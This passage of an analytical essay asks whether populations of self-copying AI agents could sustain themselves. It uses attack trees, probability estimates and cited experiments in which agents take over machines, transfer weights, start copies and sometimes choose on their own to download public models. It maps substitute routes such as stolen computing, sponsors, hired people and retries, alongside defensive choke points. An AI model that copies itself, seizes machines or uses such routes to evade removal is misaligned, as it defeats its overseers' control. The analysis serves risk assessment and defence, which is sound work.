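An agent can become more capable without copying itself to other machines. Every gain at Anthropic and OpenAI took place on computers that the companies own or rent, and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved while under its researchers' control. An agent outside a laboratory can also download a better model onto the one machine it has.

Spread could still help an agent improve, most obviously by letting it test small changes faster. Suppose its copies succeed in 19% of their attempts to replicate, and a new prompt might raise this to 25%. The agent would need about 740 attempts with each prompt to have a good chance of confirming the difference. At one attempt an hour, a single copy would take about two months. A thousand copies could finish in two hours, but they would have to send their results to one another, and defenders could look for that traffic.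 Even if the new prompt worked, it would improve only the agent's ability to copy itself.

More machines help less with research in which each experiment depends on the last. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that extra time lets a researcher learn from one result before planning the next experiment, whereas extra chips only let more experiments run at once. Captured household devices also add little computing power. The Kimwolf network of TV boxes has about as much as 40 H100s, so it would need some 200 years to perform 10^26 operations, even if home internet connections never slowed it down.

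An agent with many copies is more likely to have at least one still running when a better open-weight model comes out. But a single surviving copy can download the same model that a thousand copies could, and it has only one machine to upgrade.

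## Which capabilities are indispensable and which can replace one another

An agent that cannot improve itself can download a better model that someone else has trained. Defenders can stop a population of agents from sustaining itself by blocking a single ability if none of the abilities has a substitute like this, but blocking one may achieve little if most of them do.

### "All of these" and "any of these"

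Engineers who study failures draw a system's requirements as a tree, using AND where the system needs everything on a list and OR where any one item will do. A car needs an engine, wheels and fuel (AND), while a house can be heated by either a boiler or a fireplace (OR). *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) applied the idea to computer security, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below.

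For a population of AI agents that keeps itself going, the tree looks roughly like this:

- Computing AND a working copy AND survival
  - Computing: machines rented with the agent's earnings, OR a sponsor's machines, OR stolen ones
  - A working copy:
    - a model (the agent's own weights, OR a public download, OR a different model)
    - AND scaffolding
    - AND an installer (the agent, OR a ready-made program, OR a hired person)
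  - Survival:
    - an answer to faults (repair, OR replacement of failed copies)
    - AND an answer to countermeasures (new methods, OR updates written by people, OR copying faster than defenders remove copies)

Capability growth is missing because a population can do without it for as long as its present abilities are good enough.

The three main branches are indispensable, but something else can replace most of the agent's own capabilities. Self-copying comes closest to being an exception, partly because if people install every copy, that is by definition software deployment and not self-copying.

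Definitions also explain some of the disagreement. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-sovereign only if it has all four of their properties, including enough resources to run "without a fixed human sponsor". An agent that lost its income would no longer be self-sovereign, but a sponsor could still keep just as many copies of it running.

### How good the replacements are

| Missing ability | Possible replacement | Evidence so far |
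|---|---|---|
| Earning money | Stolen computing | Laboratory networks |
| Earning money | A sponsor | Simulation, and most agent trials |
| Repairing faults | Spare copies | Partial: simulation and malware |
| Getting weights out of a developer's systems | A public download | Laboratory runs, with open-weight models |
| Reliability | Many attempts | Laboratory networks |
| Adapting to countermeasures | Updates written by people | Malware |
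| Other missing skills | Hired people | Mostly conjecture |

Evidence on several of these comes from a program that contains no language model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a fleet of rented servers that share freely licensed videos. Each server has its own Bitcoin wallet. Every 12 hours it follows fixed rules to decide whether to renew its lease, pay for a new server or, if it is nearly out of money, send what remains to a richer server. The researchers ran the real program on a simulated payment network and server market.

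In one run, the first server started with €10,000 and no income. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and the last server expired on day 153. At €98 per server for 30 days, the same money would have kept a single server running for more than eight years. A sponsor can therefore replace earnings, but a population that multiplies on a single gift uses it up much sooner than one server would.

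In another run the servers received a simulated income. The fleet grew, then mostly stayed between 40 and 80 servers until the run ended on day 510. The median server lasted only about 60 days, which supports the earlier calculation that a group of copies that replace one another can outlast any single copy. However, these servers shut down because they ran out of money rather than because of faults they couldn't repair. The income was also generous, at about ten times the rent. The researchers set it that high because their overloaded payment network lost roughly half of the transfers.

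Stealing resources replaces earnings more completely than receiving a gift does, because agents can keep stealing as their population grows. Each new infection by Guan and colleagues' worm costs the attacker nothing extra. But an agent that steals must be good at breaking into computers, so theft replaces one demanding skill, earning money, with another.

An agent can sometimes download public model weights instead of extracting its own from a company. Some of the agents tested by Air and colleagues, most often Claude Opus 4.6, chose to do this unprompted. Downloading fully replaces extraction for an agent built on an open-weight model, but not for one built on a closed model such as Opus, whose weights are not public.

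Repeated attempts can make up for poor reliability if the failures are accidents. When Air and colleagues' agents failed after handing the copying to a second agent, it was usually because a file transfer timed out or a model ran out of room for text, so another attempt might well succeed. If attempts are independent, an agent with a 19% success rate has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 90% chance in 11.

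Repeated attempts help far less when an agent may be unable to do the job at all. GPT-5.1 produced no working copy in 85 runs, not counting refusals. Its true success rate could be as high as about 3.5%. At that rate, it would need around 65 attempts for a 90% chance of success, and each attempt could expose it.

Malware authors have often adapted programs that could not adapt themselves, as the operators of Emotet did. Each of Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers checks a shared code repository every minute and installs any change it finds, so one programmer can adapt the whole fleet. But the servers do not verify who made the change, so anyone who took over the project's account could presumably shut them all down.

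The case that an agent could hire people to do what it can't do itself is the weakest. Qu and colleagues imagine an agent recruiting people for crimes, but no agent in the business trials paid anyone to install or repair a copy of itself. Hiring someone for this seems possible, since installing software is an ordinary job, but the agent would have to find someone reliable and check their work.

Written information can also substitute for knowledge that a model lacks. Guan and colleagues distinguish what a model knows from how well it reasons. A small model may identify a type of weakness but not remember the exact commands for exploiting it. Their scaffolding supplied such details when the model needed them, and the model did much better than earlier evaluations of small models had suggested.

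### What replacements and shared causes do to the odds

Suppose an agent has to meet five requirements: find suitable machines, get access to them, install working copies, keep the copies running and get past countermeasures. Evaluators give it a 60% chance of meeting each one.

Suppose an agent must meet five independent requirements and has a 60% chance of meeting each. Its chance of meeting all five is 0.6^5, or about 8%. Now suppose two of the requirements can each be met by a second, independent method that is equally likely to work. The agent fails one of these only if both methods fail, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Its chance of meeting each of those two is therefore 84%, and its chance of meeting all five rises to 0.6^3 × 0.84^2, or about 15%.

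Finally, suppose a single underlying ability determines whether an agent meets all five requirements or none. The chance of meeting all five is then 60%, the same as for any one of them.

| Assumption | Chance of meeting all five |
|---|---|
| Independent, with no alternatives | 8% |
| Independent, two with an alternative | 15% |
| One ability decides three, the other two are independent | 22% |
| Independent, all five with an alternative | 42% |
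| One ability decides all five | 60% |

A shared cause of failure can matter more than having several good alternatives, and it makes some of them useless. An agent too incompetent to earn money may also be too incompetent to steal computing power, whereas a sponsor's money does not depend on the agent's skill.

A shared cause would also affect how much warning people get. If the five requirements are independent, 91% of agents meet some but not all of them, so evaluators will probably see many partly capable agents before a fully capable one. They would get no such warning if a single ability determined whether an agent met all five, because the first agent to meet one requirement would meet the rest.

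### Whether one general ability decides them all

The skills of a language-model agent are likely to be strongly connected, because the same weights supply all of them. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types.

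Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for common factors behind the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitated paid professional work or tasks that require tools. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. The four work-related benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance, so Zhu found no clear sign of a distinct capability for such work.

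Part of this pattern exists because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, though the size of the drop is very uncertain with so few models. Removing this effect makes sense when choosing between models released in the same month. A developer worried that its next model might cross several thresholds at once should leave the effect in, because general improvement between releases could cause that.

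Models still specialise. In Zhu's analysis, three factors predicted a model's scores on the work-related tests somewhat better than its average on the other tests did (81% of the variation instead of 77%), but this advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a second, much smaller pattern, in which models are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. This kind of specialisation does little to reduce the risk of replication, because an agent can copy and maintain itself without being good at vision or mathematics.

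The connection may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied a similar method to four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The main component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length were arriving. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to establish a trend.

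None of these studies measured months of upkeep or success against active defenders. In copying experiments, Opus 4 took control of every target but rarely left a working copy, which suggests that an agent can be strong in one skill and weak in a closely related one. Some requirements also depend on circumstances, such as whether a bank asks for a passport or how many vulnerable machines exist. The truth is probably between the independent case and the fully connected one, so the row with three connected requirements, at 22%, is more plausible than either extreme, though the 60% it starts from is only an assumption.

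### What a failed component test is worth

An agent's failure on a test of one component is reassuring only if nothing can replace that component. For example, the losses in Andon Labs' December trial are weak evidence that a population could not last, because a sponsor or stolen computing power could replace the income. It would be much more reassuring if an agent could not start a working model on any machine, unless a simple installation program could do it instead.

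Agents can also bypass a step that evaluators thought necessary. Air and colleagues expected agents to log in before gaining full control of their second set of targets. Of 114 runs, 90 included a login but 107 ended in full control, because the flaw in these targets let agents run commands without logging in. An evaluator who measured only logins would have underestimated how often agents gained full control.

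The weakest component can change from one model to the next. In the same experiments, Opus 4 transferred the weights in only 8 of the 35 runs in which it had found them. Opus 4.5 did so in 32 of 37, but only 6 of the 26 models it then started gave an answer. Opus 4.6 got an answer from 29 of 34 models. Anyone reassured by Opus 4's trouble with large transfers would have had to reconsider within six months.

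An agent that passes separate tests may still be unable to do the whole job. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. A task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so an agent might need to succeed on only 7% of attempts to have an even chance of being credited with a task. An agent that had to complete many such steps in a row, with one attempt at each, would almost certainly fail, though it might succeed if it could easily retry each step.

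Evaluators therefore need to test complete routes as well as components, and to let the agent use the replacements it would realistically have. They could give it money, public documents and a ready-made installer, then take these away one at a time. If the agent still succeeds without a particular kind of help, defenders cannot expect to stop it by denying that help alone.

### Where the routes meet

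*An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* defines a system's minimal cut sets as the smallest combinations of component failures that make the system fail. Defenders can apply the same idea to a population of agents they want to stop. The agents could obtain computing through earnings, sponsorship or theft, so defenders would have to block all three to cut it off. Finding something that all three depend on is better, because then one measure is enough.

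Dogariu and Pouwelse's fleet has no central operator, but it still has a single point of failure because it rents every server through one marketplace, SporeStack, and has no second supplier. If SporeStack stopped serving it, no server could renew its lease or create another. An agent that could find a new supplier would not have this weakness. Qu and colleagues make a similar argument about cloud companies and governments in general, writing that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence".

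Every copy of the worm built by Guan and colleagues needs access to a machine that can run its model, and few machines in their test network had a suitable chip. They say the worm has no single point of control whose removal would halt it, but a company could protect those machines first and block requests to models outside its network. These measures would work against any agent that needs such chips, however it breaks in. They would be less useful if small models could do the same work on ordinary devices.

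Faster removal helps against both agents that rent computing and agents that steal it, because a population has to replace what it loses. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental and using tests to tell people from machines. But watching rentals would not catch an agent that steals its computing, and a hired person could pass the test for the agent. Neither measure would affect a sponsor with private machines.

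### Obstacles missing from the lists

A short list of requirements leaves out many ways to fail, so it may make a lasting population look easier to achieve than it is. In Air and colleagues' experiments, for example, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B failed most often at the hand-off between two agents, which was not one of the researchers' eight milestones.

Copying a server in Dogariu and Pouwelse's fleet involves many small problems. To create a new server, an existing one has to request an invoice, pay it, obtain the machine and install the program. If it crashes partway through, it may pay twice, send money to an expired invoice or leave an empty server running. The designers wrote a recovery procedure for these cases and made the server abandon the attempt after two hours. They also had to handle full disks, failed downloads and other services that never replied.

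Even minor obstacles add up. If an agent faced ten more, each with a 90% chance of being harmless, it would get past all ten only 35% of the time. Its overall chance of success would fall from 60% to 21% in the fully connected case, and from 8% to 3% in the independent case.

Lists of requirements also leave out routes, such as the public download that some of Air and colleagues' agents thought of on their own. Many obstacles need solving only once, because an agent can pass the solution on to its copies in notes or code.

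The argument from hidden obstacles is strongest for an agent that escapes without help. Someone who releases an agent on purpose can first test it privately and fix most of its installation faults, as Dogariu and Pouwelse did with their servers. It would be much harder for them to test it against defenders who are removing copies, or to predict how many suitable machines it will find.
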